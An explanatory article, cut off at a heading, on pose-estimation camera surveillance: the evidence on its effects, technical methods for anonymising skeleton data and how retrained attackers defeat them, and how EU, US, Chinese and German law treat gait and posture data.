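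In the task, one eye saw a flickering pattern of coloured shapes while the other saw a face that gradually became clearer. The flicker keeps people from seeing the face for the first few seconds. Each student pressed a key as soon as any part of a face appeared, to show whether it was on the left or the right. The watched students took 3.02 seconds on average and the controls 3.79. The watched students were also more accurate, so they weren't just guessing sooner.

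Afterwards, 24 of the 26 watched students who rated the feeling of being watched called it mild, and none thought it had affected their performance. Their anxiety scores hadn't risen. Many students in the control group also reported a mild feeling of being watched, although nobody was watching them.

The students might have tried harder because they were on camera. To check, the team repeated the experiment with 42 other people and striped patterns in place of faces, and found almost no difference between the groups (3.81 and 3.86 seconds). Seymour and colleagues conclude that being watched sharpens the detection of faces in particular, but the second experiment was too imprecise to establish that. Its margin of error ran from 0.88 seconds in one direction to 0.98 in the other, so the effect could have been as large as the one for faces. By a rough calculation from the published figures,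 the two effects differ by about one and a half times the standard error of that difference, less than the two that researchers usually require.

The paper also has inconsistencies. Its abstract gives 24 watched students and 30 controls, but its methods section gives 30 watched and 24 controls, which fits the results better. According to the paper, the team excluded people who scored above 39 on a general anxiety scale, yet the average score it reports for both groups is 47.9. The main result is interesting, but another laboratory should repeat the experiment with more people before anyone relies on it.

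Even if the finding holds up, it shows a change in perception but doesn't show harm. Seymour and colleagues suggest that surveillance could matter for public mental health, partly because people with psychosis or social anxiety are unusually sensitive to others' gaze, but they didn't test anyone's mental health. The students in their experiment also sat in a booth for one session with cameras pointed at them, which is very different from walking past a camera on a lamp post every day.

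The experiment and the surveys can both be right, because a questionnaire can't detect a change that people are unaware of. Mannheim residents who say the cameras don't affect them are reporting what they have noticed. The students in the booth said much the same, even though they responded faster to faces. That faster response doesn't mean a person is secretly unhappy with the camera.

### The protest someone skips

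Civil-liberties groups worry most that people will give up lawful activities, such as going to a demonstration, a mosque or a gay bar, because somebody may be watching. Neither the surveys nor the booth experiment measured this chilling effect.

A general survey could easily miss people who stay away from demonstrations because of cameras. Suppose 1 per cent of residents would normally join a demonstration and a quarter of them stay at home because of the cameras. The demonstration would lose a quarter of its crowd, but the survey would find only 0.25 per cent of residents staying away, or about 14 people in a sample of 5,487, too few to show up in percentages rounded to whole numbers. The people most likely to stay away, such as activists or migrants with an uncertain right to remain, may also be the least likely to answer a questionnaire from the city.

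Researchers can find such effects when they have a record of what people did before and after learning of the surveillance. In 2016 the legal scholar Jon Penney reported that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics dropped abruptly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by US intelligence. Wikipedia counts page views automatically, but on a public square researchers would have to count the crowds at similar events with and without the cameras, and allow for differences in the weather, the cause people gathered for and the police presence. They could also interview people who have stopped attending, and organisers are more likely than the city to know who those people are.

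## Tests of technical protections

People who rate stick figures as safer than video can't check this protection for themselves. Engineers have tested several kinds of protection. Some stop a clear picture from forming, some delete or obscure the picture soon after it is taken, and some alter the skeleton so that it reveals less about the person. Depending on the method, the original may be visible to the camera's owner, the police or nobody.

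### Spoiling the picture on purpose

Software that blurs faces must first receive a sharp picture, which anyone who breaks into the camera can copy. Protection built into the lens is meant to avoid this, and *Privacy-preserving Optics for Enhancing Protection in Face De-identification* (2024) applies it to faces. *Privacy-Preserving Pose Estimation for Human-Robot Interaction* uses a simpler method, a translucent film over a robot's camera. The camera records only shadows, which software enhances enough to estimate the pose. The user controls the film, and while it is on, nobody, including the robot's maker, can see a clear picture.

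Hinojosa, Niebles and Arguello (2021), in *Learning Privacy-preserving Optics for Human Pose Estimation*, designed a distorting lens. They described its surface as a sum of 350 standard distortions and tuned the strength of each one, along with part of the OpenPose network, to locate body joints correctly and make the recorded picture very different from the real scene. In simulation, OpenPose scored 0.302 with this lens and 0.421 with a normal one, on a standard measure of pose accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. It scored 0.197 with an ordinary lens out of focus and 0.067 when the picture was shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

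The team also tested the lens against well-informed attackers. An attacker who knows exactly how a lens spreads light can try to calculate the sharp picture from the blurred one. This method revealed faces behind the out-of-focus lens but not behind the designed lens. The team then retrained a face-recognition network on pictures distorted by the lens. Retraining helped on one collection of faces, but the network still did little better than guessing on another, which shows people at different ages.

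The physical prototype is much less developed than the simulation. Its mirror could produce only 15 of the 350 distortions, and the team tested it on 150 laboratory pictures. The designed lens also failed to give the poses of people far from the camera. Hinojosa and colleagues reply that distant people have less privacy to lose, which is reasonable in a living room, but a police camera on a square films mostly distant people. The lens also protects only the picture, so if it delivers accurate joints, as intended, the skeleton can still help to identify the person.

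Depth cameras measure distance and thermal cameras measure heat, so neither records a colour picture. Baldassini, Pistolesi and Lazzerini (2025) note in *Don’t call it privacy-preserving or human-centric pose estimation* that depth images still show the shape and size of the body and that thermal images can reveal physiological traits. Classifiers identified volunteers about 80 per cent of the time from the NTU RGB+D skeletons, which came from Kinect depth sensors. Switching sensors therefore hides a face from a human viewer but doesn't prevent software from recognising the person.

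### Deleting, blurring and restoring

Most systems use ordinary cameras, with a promise that the images will be deleted quickly. *Understanding Policy and Technical Aspects of AI-Enabled Smart Video Surveillance* (Rahimi Ardabili, Danesh Pazho et al., 2023) describes REVAMP²T, a research system that destroys each image after processing it and never sends it over the network. Its designers say that even people with direct access to the system can't get at personal information. That holds only while the software is unchanged, because anyone who can update the camera can also make it save the images. Deleting images may also do little to limit tracking. REVAMP²T is designed to follow people from camera to camera, and it does so using lists of numbers that no human can read.

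Working from poses instead of full pictures reduces accuracy. In the system that Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues designed for places such as car parks, using poses lowered the score for detecting unusual events from 97.5 to 73.7 out of 100, and the score for recognising actions from 96 to 83.1. Aldegheri (2022), in *Preserving data privacy and accuracy of human pose estimation software*, also found that the most accurate pose programs can become inaccurate on small devices because they can't keep up and skip frames. Simpler networks did better once the software smoothed their output and filled the gaps.

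In De Coninck and Gamba's (2026) system for checking posture at work, a device near or inside the camera alters the video, and a central server estimates poses from the altered version. The server's owner doesn't receive the original video and can use a large or secret model without installing it on every camera.

Blurring on the operator's own server protects much less. Milestone, a video software supplier, offers a privacy mask with adjustable strength, but according to Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues the actual video stays accessible. The mask therefore hides people from a guard glancing at a screen but not from the company that stores the recordings. Blurring can also make pose estimates less accurate. *MaskBench*, a set of tests for researchers who want to share video, compares how well seven pose-estimation programs work when the people in a video are blurred, pixelated, outlined or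 filled in.

Some engineers want the police to be able to undo the protection. Huang, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Recoverable Anonymization for Pose Estimation*, trained one network to obscure the people in a picture and another to restore them for "authorized personnel" such as law enforcement. The obscured people look much like blurred or pixelated ones, but the training lets the first network depart somewhat from a plain blur so that it can hide information useful for finding joints and restoring the person. The background stays sharp so that a viewer can tell a jogger in a park from a thief running out of a shop.

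A blurred-looking figure in this system contains more information than a viewer can see, since the restoring network can reconstruct the person's appearance from it. Anyone who steals a copy of that network can do the same. An attacker who obtained only the obscuring network could run ordinary photographs through it and train a new restorer on the resulting pairs. Huang and colleagues measured privacy by how different the obscured picture looked from the original and by how badly an ordinary pose program did on it. Neither measure shows whether a face recogniser trained on such pictures would fail. The restored picture is also a problem as court evidence, because the network generates it and may fill in details of the face wrongly.

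### Training a program to hide identity

Other protections alter the skeleton data itself. Moon and colleagues, who showed how much skeletons reveal about identity, also built an anonymiser, a program meant to hide identity in skeleton data while keeping the action recognisable. The simpler version works one frame at a time. A small network takes the coordinates of the 25 joints and calculates a shift for each, which the program adds to the joint's original position.

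Two classifiers, both already trained on unaltered skeletons, guide the anonymiser's training. One recognises the action and stays fixed. The other recognises the person and keeps learning from the altered skeletons, so that the anonymiser always faces an up-to-date opponent. The anonymiser and the identity classifier take turns, and their training pulls the same quantity in opposite directions:

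CE(y, h(f(x))) − α · CE(z, g(f(x))) + β · ‖x − f(x)‖²

Here x is the original skeleton sequence, f(x) the altered one, y the true action and z the true person. The action classifier is h and the identity classifier is g. Cross-entropy (CE) is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a classifier gives to the right answer, so a higher score means a worse prediction. A probability of 90 per cent scores 0.11, and a probability of 2.5 per cent scores 3.69.

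The anonymiser is trained to minimise the whole quantity. The first term shrinks when the action classifier is right, the second lowers the total when the identity classifier is wrong, and the third shrinks when the altered skeleton stays close to the original. α and β weight the identity and closeness terms. The identity classifier is trained to maximise the same quantity, which it does by identifying the person correctly.

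An attacker can still learn from a classifier that is reliably wrong. If it labels every man a woman and every woman a man, reversing its answers gives the correct sex. When training the anonymiser, Moon and colleagues therefore replaced the second term with a reward for uncertainty, which is greatest when the identity classifier gives all 40 people the same probability. This didn't always work. They trained separate anonymisers to hide sex, and after one of them a sex classifier was right only 42 per cent of the time, so reversing its answers would have given the correct sex 58 per cent of the time.

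The protection cut the share of clips in which a classifier named the right person from 81 to 4 per cent, close to the 2.5 per cent expected from random guessing, while action recognition fell only from 95 to 92 per cent. Random noise strong enough to cut identification to 17 per cent also cut action recognition to 27 per cent. But the protection was sensitive to its settings, and increasing β from 10 to 15 raised identification from 4 to 17 per cent. The team also apparently chose the best settings using the same clips on which it reported the results, which makes the protection look more effective than it is.

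An anonymiser of this kind also hides only the traits that its opposing model is trained to detect. Moon and colleagues tested whether they could hide identity on one dataset and sex on another, but did not check whether a skeleton altered to hide identity still reveals sex, age or illness.

### Attackers who know the method

The classifier that scored 4 per cent was trained on unaltered skeletons. Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2023) explain in *A False Sense of Privacy* why such a test overstates protection. An anonymiser might cut every photograph of a face into blocks and shuffle them in the same order each time. A recogniser trained on ordinary faces would fail completely, so the test would show near-perfect privacy. But anyone who worked out the order could put the blocks back, and a recogniser trained on shuffled faces might identify people without doing so.

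A realistic test uses an adaptive attacker, someone who knows how the anonymiser works and trains a recognition model on its output. The attacker needs labelled recordings of the people they want to find, and either a copy of the anonymiser or some way to run data through it. Security engineers routinely assume that attackers will learn how a protection works, which is sensible here because a supplier may ship the anonymiser inside thousands of devices.

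Hanisch and colleagues tested protections on recordings of 57 people, each walking 20 times with reflective markers on the body. They altered the walks in several ways, such as keeping only the legs, keeping only the changes between frames, or adding noise. Recognisers trained on the original walks did no better than chance (about 1.8 per cent accuracy) against any of the methods. Recognisers trained on altered walks did much better against most of them. Heavy noise still kept recognition close to chance in most tests, but the team didn't measure whether the noisy walks were useful for other purposes.

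Blurring also protected faces poorly. Hanisch and colleagues blurred pictures of 1,000 celebrities, and a recogniser that had trained extensively on blurred faces identified more than 60 per cent of them. None of the other recognisers reached 30 per cent, although they had also learned from blurred pictures of the same people. The team therefore recommends testing with several different recognisers and with small groups of people who are easy to tell apart, since attackers can often narrow down the candidates using other information, such as whose device sent the data.

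Training on a larger share of altered data doesn't always help the attacker. With light noise, recognition of the walks was best when only a quarter of the training data was noisy. A test that uses a single retrained recogniser can therefore underestimate how well an attacker who tries several mixes of training data would do.

### Putting the movement on another body

Motion retargeting replaces the body's proportions, most of which remain when an anonymiser only nudges joints. Animators use it to make a cartoon character copy an actor, and *Adversary-Guided Motion Retargeting for Skeleton Anonymization* adapts it to privacy. One network condenses a clip into a description of the movement, and another into a description of the body and personal style. The program replaces the second description with one from a dummy skeleton. A third network combines this with the movement description to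 build a new clip, which should show the dummy doing what the real person did.

It is hard to separate an action from the way a person performs it. The team trained the networks on pairs of volunteers performing the same two actions in front of the same camera, so that the networks would learn what the performances had in common. With ordinary retargeting, a woman's movement transferred to a man's skeleton still looked like a man imitating her style. The privacy version adds classifiers that penalise any trace of identity in the movement description. In the team's own test, it cut identification from 85 per cent to between 6 and 12 per cent, depending on whether all clips used the same dummy, but the attacker had trained only on original skeletons. When the same group later let the attacker retrain, identification rose to 24 per cent, and a user who retrained could recognise only 20 per cent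 of the actions.

A newer version, DisentangledTMR, separates body and movement better. Like the other retargeting methods, it needs a dummy skeleton, and it needs the complete clip before it can produce any output. It could protect a hospital's archive of recorded walks, but not a live stream used to raise alarms within seconds.

### MIRAGE

Carr and colleagues built MIRAGE to anonymise live streams. Like Moon's anonymiser, it adds a correction to every joint in every frame, but it calculates the correction from all the frames so far, so it can respond to how a person moves as well as to their current pose. It uses no dummy and no future frames, and on a server's graphics processor it takes about 8 milliseconds per frame for a short clip.

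MIRAGE's training resembles that of Moon's method, with some additions. Classifiers predict the person's identity from the altered skeleton and from the network's internal description of it, and the training rewards MIRAGE when they are wrong. It also rewards keeping the action recognisable and making the output hard to distinguish from real skeletons, and it penalises large changes in position, speed and bone length. Even so, MIRAGE moves each joint by 21 centimetres on average, compared with 9 for Moon's method.

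Carr and colleagues tested all the methods on the NTU RGB+D dataset, using data from its 40 volunteers. In the table, an attacker or user who retrains has trained a new classifier on altered skeletons, while the others use a classifier trained on raw data. All figures come from the same type of network.

| Data | People identified, attacker retrains | Actions recognised, user retrains | People identified, no retraining | Actions recognised, no retraining |
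|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw skeletons | 75.4% | 89.1% | 75.4% | 89.1% |
| Moon and colleagues | 69.4% | 88.7% | 44.3% | 88.7% |
| MIRAGE | 43.4% | 83.9% | 10.4% | 37.0% |
| DisentangledTMR (retargeting) | 12.2% | 55.4% | 22.1% | 75.8% |

Moon's method gives almost no protection against an attacker who retrains, lowering identification by only six percentage points. The table doesn't fully account for the gap between this attacker's 69 per cent and the 4 per cent that Moon and colleagues published, because Carr and colleagues trained the method again with different classifiers, and even their attacker without retraining reached 44 per cent. The rise from 44 to 69 per cent is a fair measure of the effect of retraining.

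MIRAGE protects better, but 43 per cent is still 17 times the 2.5 per cent expected from random guessing. The strongest of six retrained attackers, a different network trained for longer, reached 49.3 per cent. Carr and colleagues rightly conclude that the method "reduces identity leakage; it does not anonymize". Combining several clips of the same person may also improve an attacker's accuracy. An employer with 40 workers and ten clips of one of them could combine ten guesses, and would usually get the right name unless the wrong guesses were mostly for the same colleague.

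Users of MIRAGE have to retrain their software, because an action classifier trained on ordinary skeletons recognises only 37 per cent of actions in MIRAGE's output. Shrinking MIRAGE's corrections to 30 per cent of their size raises this to about 78 per cent, but a retrained attacker then identifies people 60 per cent of the time.

In the retargeting row, retraining made both the attacker's and the user's classifiers less accurate, for reasons that are unclear. Neither party has to retrain, so an attacker would choose the classifier that identifies 22 per cent of clips, and a user would keep the one that recognises 76 per cent of actions. On these figures, retargeting loses about eight points of action recognition compared with MIRAGE and cuts identification by half. It looks like the better choice for anyone who can wait for the complete clip, although Carr and colleagues didn't test it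 against their strongest attackers.

Protection also varies from person to person. When attackers hadn't retrained their recognisers, the typical volunteer was almost never recognised after MIRAGE, but one person was identified in 44 per cent of their clips. The same two people were the most exposed for seven of the twelve recognisers. Someone with an unusual build or walk may therefore get much less protection than the published average.

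The tests leave out several situations that matter outside a laboratory. All the identification tests were closed-set, so they don't show how many false matches an attacker would get in a crowd. An earlier program that judges whether two clips show the same stranger fell from 67 per cent accuracy to chance on MIRAGE's output, but it had been trained only on raw skeletons, so it was the kind of weak attacker that Hanisch and colleagues warn about. Carr and colleagues also exclude attackers who try to infer sex, age or health, or who can see the original stream.

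That last exclusion limits what skeleton anonymisers can protect against, because the organisation that films people has the original data. An anonymiser can protect a clinic's patients when the clinic sends their movement data to an outside company, or limit the damage if thieves copy the company's files. On Hansaplatz, the police own both the cameras and the software, so an anonymiser would protect passers-by from the police only if the police chose to run it and discard everything else.

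### Measuring privacy before claiming it

Many of these systems are called privacy-preserving or human-centric. In a position paper presented at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025, Baldassini and colleagues argue that nobody should use these labels for pose estimation without measuring its privacy. They write that researchers compare pose programs almost entirely by accuracy and rarely define privacy in terms that anyone could test or connect to the law. They also criticise several assumptions, including that dropping colour video guarantees privacy and that a system is private if it doesn't store or send data.

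One proposal includes four indicators. A privacy score would rate how sensitive the input is, rating colour video worse than data with less personal detail. A pipeline penalty would add points for risky steps, such as one point for processing on a nearby shared server and two for processing in the cloud. A legal label would state whether the system complies with data protection and AI law. A re-identification test would run recognition networks on the output to see whether they can re-identify the person.

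The fourth indicator is the most useful because it measures what can happen to the people filmed. The others mostly describe the design, and a system could score well on all three while releasing skeletons that identify people three times out of four. A re-identification test can also mislead if the recogniser has not been trained on anonymised data. Moon's method would have passed such a test with its original figure of 4 per cent. A benchmark would need to require retrained attackers and report how many people they choose from, the average result and the worst result for an individual. *Evaluation of Human Visual Privacy Protection* (Abdulaziz, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2025) offers a framework and a benchmark dataset for judging protections applied to images, so support for common tests extends beyond one position paper.

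Without a definition, one word can also cover quite different promises. *Differentially Private 2D Human Pose Estimation* (2025) offers a mathematical guarantee, which most protections lack. Its method adds noise during training so that the finished network depends very little on any single picture. A parameter called ε limits that dependence. At ε = 0.8, including or leaving out one picture can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 2.2 (e to the power 0.8), apart from a very small allowance for failure. At that setting, the network still placed 82.6 per cent of keypoints correctly. The guarantee covers only the people whose pictures trained the network, not pedestrians later filmed by a camera that uses it. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise "differentially private pose estimation" for a system that tracks everyone on a square.

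### What hiding identity leaves untouched

Even perfect anonymisation would not protect people from the consequences of an alert. When software reports a fight, officers go to the location and can stop or search the people there without knowing their names. If they ask for identity papers, the names enter police records without any recognition software.

Anonymisers are designed to keep actions detectable. The first term in Moon's formula rewards a skeleton in which the classifier still detects an action such as a punch. MIRAGE does the same. If the user wanted to detect unusual walking, a good anonymiser would also preserve an unusual walk, so somebody with cerebral palsy could set off the same alerts even though the data no longer identified them.

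These protections can increase the number of people wrongly stopped. Every method in the table lowers the accuracy of action recognition at least slightly, and some lower it a great deal. Because fights are so rare, even a small rise in the share of passers-by wrongly flagged means many more false alarms. The tests measured how often a classifier chose the right action from a list of 49, such as drinking or waving, but none measured the share of passers-by wrongly flagged. A police force would need to know how often a system using altered skeletons would mistake a hug between friends for a fight and trigger a patrol.

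## How laws and regulators treat posture and movement data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers only personal data. This gives operators a reason to call skeleton data anonymous, because the GDPR doesn't restrict how they store, sell or analyse records that can't be traced to anyone. The EU's AI Act also restricts some kinds of analysis, even when nobody is identified. Police need a further legal basis, usually a police law, to run pose-tracking software on a public square.

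### When a skeleton is personal data

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under the law's preamble, a person is identifiable if the operator or somebody else is reasonably likely to have the means to identify them, for example by "singling out" one individual in a group. On Hansaplatz, the police hold the video from which the software makes its stick figures, so the figures are personal data while both exist. Deleting them after a few seconds shortens that period but doesn't exempt the system from the law.

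Skeleton data that leaves the organisation is a harder case, for example when a clinic sends recorded walks to a software company that never meets the patients. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on coded comments that a banking authority had passed to the consultancy Deloitte. It held that coded data can be personal data for the organisation that has the key but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The software company could rely on that reasoning, but it would need evidence that it can't identify the patients. The success of retrained attackers against MIRAGE counts against such a claim, but those attackers had labelled recordings of every candidate. A company without such recordings would find identification much harder.

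### When it is biometric data

Biometric data get stronger protection than ordinary personal data. Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines them as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. British law has kept almost the same wording. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) quotes it and gives recognition by voice or walk as examples.

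Pose estimation is clearly technical processing, and a person's build and walk are physical and behavioural characteristics. The dispute is about whether they allow unique identification, for which the definition sets no accuracy threshold. A lawyer for a passer-by could cite the laboratory tests in which software usually picked the right volunteer out of 40, while a lawyer for the operator could cite an open-set test in which FarSight's gait module missed most of the people sought. Accuracy depends on the length of the recording, the camera and the number of candidates.

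Biometric data gets the strictest protection only if the operator uses it to identify someone. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person, apart from listed exceptions such as explicit consent. The same skeleton file can therefore be ordinary personal data when a fall alarm uses it and specially protected data when an operator uses it to find a person by their gait.

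The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, distinguishes between classifying and identifying people in its guidelines on video devices. In its example, a shop that classifies customers by age and sex to choose an advertisement is not covered by Article 9 of the GDPR, provided it doesn't create templates that identify them. A shop that wants to recognise returning customers is covered, even if it never learns their names. Re-identification therefore counts as identification, which matters for any system that follows people from camera to camera by the way they walk.

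Article 9 also protects health data, and software can create health data by inference. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner can disclose sensitive information, because readers can infer the official's sexual orientation from it. By the same logic, a program that labels a walk as Parkinsonian produces health data about the walker. However, the Board's guidelines say that video of somebody in a wheelchair is not automatically health data, since otherwise nearly every street camera would need an exception. An operator can therefore keep footage of someone limping under the ordinary rules, but the stricter rules would apply if it searched its footage for limps.

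### Laws that name gait

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and state laws define biometric data in different ways. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the best known, because it lets people sue a company for $1,000 if it breaks the law negligently and $5,000 if it does so recklessly or on purpose. The act covers retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. This list is closed and does not include gait, and the act expressly excludes physical descriptions such as height and weight. Texas has a similar list.

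A shop in Illinois that tracked 17 body points would probably fall outside the act. Using Sapiens2 would be riskier, because that model also locates hundreds of points on the face and hands, which a court might consider a scan of their geometry. The shop could cite a 2024 decision in which a federal appeals court ruled for Meta, holding that data, including face measurements, must be capable of identifying a person to count as a biometric identifier.

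California and Washington both name gait.

| Law | Gait named? | Main condition | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | No, but covers "behavioural characteristics" | Allows or confirms unique identification | Police, who follow a parallel EU directive |
| Illinois, Biometric Information Privacy Act | No | One of the listed scans or prints | State and local government |
| California, Consumer Privacy Act | Yes, "gait patterns or rhythms" | Used, or meant for use, to establish identity | Government and smaller businesses |
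| Washington, My Health My Data Act | Yes, "gait patterns or rhythms" | Identifies a consumer | Government, and people in their role as employees |

Washington's and California's laws both name gait, but they still require a link to identity, so software that flags a shopper for slipping something into a bag may not be handling biometric data in either state. Washington's act excludes employees, so a warehouse worker there can't use it against an employer who records bending and lifting. California's act has covered employees since 2023. Neither law applies to city police forces.

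China has rules specifically for gait. Its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 classes biometric identification information as sensitive, so organisations may handle it only for a specific purpose, when sufficiently necessary, and under strict protection. Official guidance from 2024 lists gait, faces and fingerprints as examples of this information. A voluntary national standard on the security of gait recognition data, GB/T 41773-2022, took effect in May 2023.

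Article 26 of the Chinese law allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only where public security requires them and clear signs are posted. Using the images for any other purpose requires separate consent, so a shopping centre could not reuse security footage to study how its customers walk unless they agreed. The article does little to limit the police, because their work is public security. A regulation in force since April 2025 also requires operators of public security video systems to keep footage for at least 30 days, so the prompt deletion that regulators praised at Hamburg's pool would be unlawful for those systems.

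### Judging movement without identifying anyone

Behaviour detection usually doesn't require identifying people, so laws built around identification cover it poorly. Article 3(34) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 defines biometric data much as the GDPR does, but without the condition of unique identification. The preamble lists body shape, gait and posture among the features that software may recognise. A skeleton too crude to identify anyone on its own can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act, as long as it relates to an identifiable person.

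The act also bans particular uses, and these bans have applied since February 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*). The European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets them in the same month. Three of the bans concern biometric data. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has final authority over how the act is interpreted, but they indicate how the Commission intends to coordinate enforcement, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025).

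Emotion recognition at work and in education is illegal unless it serves medical or safety reasons. The ban mentions only emotions, but the act's definition of an emotion recognition system also includes intentions, and the Commission reads the ban the same way, as Freshfields explains. Fatigue and pain don't count as emotions. A camera system that detects a driver falling asleep is therefore outside the ban, while one that classifies a driver as angry is banned unless the employer can show a safety reason.

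In one of the Commission's examples, reported by the law firm Wiggin, an employer may not use software that infers from gestures or facial expressions that a member of staff is angry with a customer. But a call centre may analyse its customers' voices for emotion, according to a summary by another law firm, CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*. This ban would therefore allow a shop with a camera above a till to look for anger in the customer but not in the cashier. Emotion recognition is no more reliable for customers than for staff, but legislators were concerned about the power that employers and schools have over people who can't easily leave.

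**Biometric categorisation** is illegal if it sorts individuals to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover sex, age, disability or health, which experiments have inferred from movement with some success. No study of walking has shown that software can infer someone's political opinions. The ban therefore covers hardly any of the inferences that software can currently make from skeleton data.

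**Real-time remote biometric identification** by police in public places is illegal, with narrow exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people or particular victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority normally has to approve each use beforehand, and the country must have passed a law that allows it. The ban covers comparing the way people walk with a watchlist as well as comparing their faces. It doesn't apply to shops, which would instead have to satisfy Article 9 of the GDPR, or to police searches of recorded footage, which have separate conditions.

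### Why a punch detector escapes the bans

A program that monitors a public square and outputs only "punch", a confidence score and a position doesn't identify anyone, because it doesn't compare the skeleton with stored data about known people. It also doesn't assign anyone to a race, a religion or any of the other listed groups. The ban on emotion recognition doesn't apply either, since the square isn't a workplace or school for the people crossing it. Even in a school corridor, the operator would have a good defence. Under the act's preamble, detecting an obvious gesture or movement is not emotion recognition unless the operator uses it to infer an emotion.

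Another prohibition covers software that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It doesn't apply to software that detects punches, which reports something already happening. A program that rated people as likely thieves because of the way they stood around would come closer to being prohibited.

Small changes to the output can move the same cameras into another category.

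| What the software does | Where | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a punch | Public square | Outside the bans |
| Reports that someone intends to attack | Public square | Not banned, but high-risk as emotion recognition |
| Reports that a worker is angry | Warehouse | Banned, apart from medical or safety uses |
| Estimates passers-by's sex or age | Shopping street | Not banned, probably high-risk |
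| Matches walks with a police watchlist, live | Public square | Banned, apart from the narrow exceptions |

Sometimes only the name of a label separates the first two rows. Developers train both programs on similar clips, and a list that includes "aggressive behaviour" falls between the two, because aggression can mean a visible act or a hostile intention. Regulators would have to look at how the operator describes and uses the alert, and at what the training examples show. Adding face recognition, as the governing parties in Baden-Württemberg plan, would also change the legal position, because a live search for faces by police falls under the ban on real-time identification.

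High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must manage risks, use suitable training data, let people supervise the systems, build in automatic logs and state the systems' accuracy in the instructions. Outsiders have lacked logs and accuracy figures in Mannheim, so it matters whether the police's software counts as high-risk.

Annex III, the act's list of high-risk uses, doesn't mention fights or suspicious movement, but it does include police systems for profiling people while detecting crimes. EU law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as behaviour, location or movements. That definition fits a punch detector fairly well. The police could argue that their software evaluates a scene, not a person, and keeps no profile of anybody. But the software gives each skeleton a tracking number, which weakens that argument because every score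 belongs to one particular person in the picture. I think profiling is the better description, but a regulator or court could reasonably take the narrower view.

Annex III of the EU AI Act covers software that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, so a product like the one in Optifye's video would be high-risk even if it did not infer emotions. The annex also lists systems that detect cheating in exams. It does not list fall alarms in care homes, though these might be high-risk as medical devices.

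None of these duties apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, an amendment that took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those used in policing, employment and education, as National Law Review reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date also applies to biometrics, while high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. The amendment also added two prohibitions, which cover sexual deepfakes and images of child abuse, not movement. They took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Berlin's cameras at Kottbusser Tor will therefore have been in continuous use for 13 months before any high-risk duties could apply to them.

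Until then, most of the regulation comes from data protection law. Large-scale monitoring of a public place requires an impact assessment under the GDPR, and the directive for police has a comparable rule. Both laws also restrict decisions based solely on automated processing if they seriously affect someone. Police forces say an officer always makes the decision, which normally means this restriction does not apply. In 2023, however, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. If officers sent a patrol after almost every alert, a person they stopped could argue that the software had in effect made the decision.

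### German police laws

Germany's 16 states are responsible for policing, and each needs a law for its police cameras. In 2018 the Constitutional Court made that requirement stricter by ruling that automatic number-plate checks interfere with the rights of every driver they scan, including those whose plates don't match and whose data the police delete at once. Skeleton-tracking software also checks everybody to find a few, so by the same logic people who trigger no alert have a constitutional interest in how the law limits the system.

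Section 44 of Baden-Württemberg's police law allows cameras at spots where crime is clearly higher than in the rest of the municipality and where the police have reason to expect more of it. A camera project that cuts crime can therefore lose its legal basis, as happened with Mannheim's earlier cameras. Police may use automatic analysis only to detect patterns of behaviour that point to a crime.

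Hamburg's trial relies on the state's police data-processing law. Berlin's 2025 amendment bans biometric identification and automatic police measures but did not require the police to publish which movements the software is set to detect, so nobody outside can check whether an alert at Kottbusser Tor was within the law's limits.

A law that lets police monitor a square doesn't automatically let them give the recordings to a developer, so using the recordings for training needs separate permission. A 2025 Hamburg law lets police use personal data they already hold to train and test learning systems if altered data is unsuitable or anonymising would take disproportionate effort. Baden-Württemberg and Berlin passed comparable rules later that year. These provisions could let developers train systems on footage of real fights instead of acted ones, which would probably reduce false alarms.

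That improvement reduces the privacy of the people in the recordings. Someone who was beaten up on Hansaplatz can become a training example without agreeing to it or knowing about it. Cormier's argument that training needs more intrusive data than live use applies fully here, because blurring faces can make the joint positions less accurate, and a network keeps what it has learned after the police delete the clips. A stricter law could require the victim's consent, or at least an independent check of every batch of data the police hand over.

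### Two regulators, two verdicts

Hamburg's data protection authority has been involved in the Hansaplatz project from the start and regards it as moderate, while Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, criticises the project at Kottbusser Tor. Both authorities apply the same GDPR and police directive.

The split is at least partly due to differences between the projects, since Hamburg told the public which movements its software looks for and Berlin did not. The regulators also get involved at different stages. An authority that advises on a trial can obtain changes before the cameras go live, but may then find it harder to condemn the result. An authority that objects from outside stays more independent but may have less influence on the settings. In either case, the state parliament decides whether the police get the power to use the software.

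### France's experiment by statute

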